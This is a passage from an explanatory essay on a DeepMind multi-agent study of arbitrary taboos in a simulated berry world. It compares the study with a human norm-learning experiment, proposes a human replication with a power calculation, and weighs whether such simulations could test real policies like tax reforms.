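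The berry agents have something in common with both views, because they have a built-in motive to punish, as nativists believe humans do, but must learn how to punish through general trial and error. If the nativists are right about the motive, evolution has already supplied the reward that Köster and colleagues had to add, although how it did so still needs explaining. The practice account would remain possible as long as children improve through experience. If Heyes is right, practice could matter more, but learning may also have to explain the motive to punish (an inference).

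*Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021) provides evidence that people adapt to norms in a way that simple learning models can describe. In the study, 276 people each played an online game with three computer programs. The four players collected stars on a grid and could zap one another. Depending on the condition, a zap either sent its target to a time-out zone for three turns or gave the target a small bonus star. Participants played 70 turns with one set of programs and then 70 with another set that behaved differently.

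At first, people zapped more when the programs around them did. When they joined a new group, they adjusted to its behaviour in every condition except one. Those who had started among programs that fired harmful zaps kept zapping when they joined a group that didn't. Hertz's models suggest that people learned faster from seeing a zap than from seeing someone hold back, and more readily attributed harmful behaviour to the whole group.

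This suggests that people may find it harder than the berry agents did to stop shooting innocent neighbours. But the comparison is limited because participants' zaps didn't punish anyone for breaking a rule. Participants also received a fixed $3.50 however many stars they collected, so they had little reason not to waste turns on zapping.

Neither Hertz nor Partington and colleagues studied whether enforcing one rule makes people more likely to comply with another. Désilets and colleagues came closer with a survey experiment in which people showed a slight tendency to carry a way of punishing from one norm to another, but they didn't measure compliance either. Köster and colleagues mention research on cultural "tightness", the strength of norms and sanctions across a whole society. If tight societies enforce many different norms strictly, that would fit a general enforcement skill. It would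 also fit a common cause, such as an outside threat that makes people less tolerant of any deviation (an inference).

A more direct test would put groups of people in a version of the berry game. Every group would have a taboo on a berry with a delayed harmful effect, and half would also have a harmless taboo. The game should use an unfamiliar and fairly difficult way of punishing, because adults are already practiced at showing disapproval. If the effect on people were 0.7 standard deviations, half the largest effect in the berry world, researchers would need about 33 groups per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. With eight people per group, the study would need about 530 participants (own arithmetic), which is large but feasible.

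### From simulated berries to real policies

In their post for DeepMind, Köster and colleagues argue that policies often fail because societies and their environments are far more complex than the models used to predict a policy's effects. They hope that if simulations with learning agents became realistic enough, policymakers might be able to test interventions in them first, such as a tax code designed to promote both productivity and fairness.

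The post makes one encouraging comparison with human behaviour. In another study, agents learned to cooperate by taking turns to clean a river, as human players did, although other arrangements were possible, such as dividing the river into territories. This is useful evidence for that game. But a simulation that matches what people do under one set of rules may not predict how they respond when the rules change, which is what a policymaker needs to know (an inference).

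A harder test would use a tax reform that has happened. Researchers would build the simulation using only data from before the reform, record its predictions, and compare them with what people did. They would also check whether the simulation predicted better than a simple economic model. It would have to succeed with several different reforms, since one success could be luck. The simulated taxpayers should be able to evade the tax, move away and vote against it, because real ones can.

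The predictions should also hold when researchers change technical settings with no real-world counterpart. Predictions from the berry world might not, because with longer training sequences its agents might learn about the poison without any taboo.

The experiment also can't show how long a harmless taboo would benefit a human society. The taboo significantly raised collective return for about 300 million training steps, which would be nearly ten years if a step corresponded to a second of human life, or about 570 years if it corresponded to a minute (own arithmetic). Köster and colleagues don't propose a conversion, and the experiment provides no basis for one. A policymaker deciding whether to keep a pointless rule therefore couldn't tell which stage of training their society had reached.
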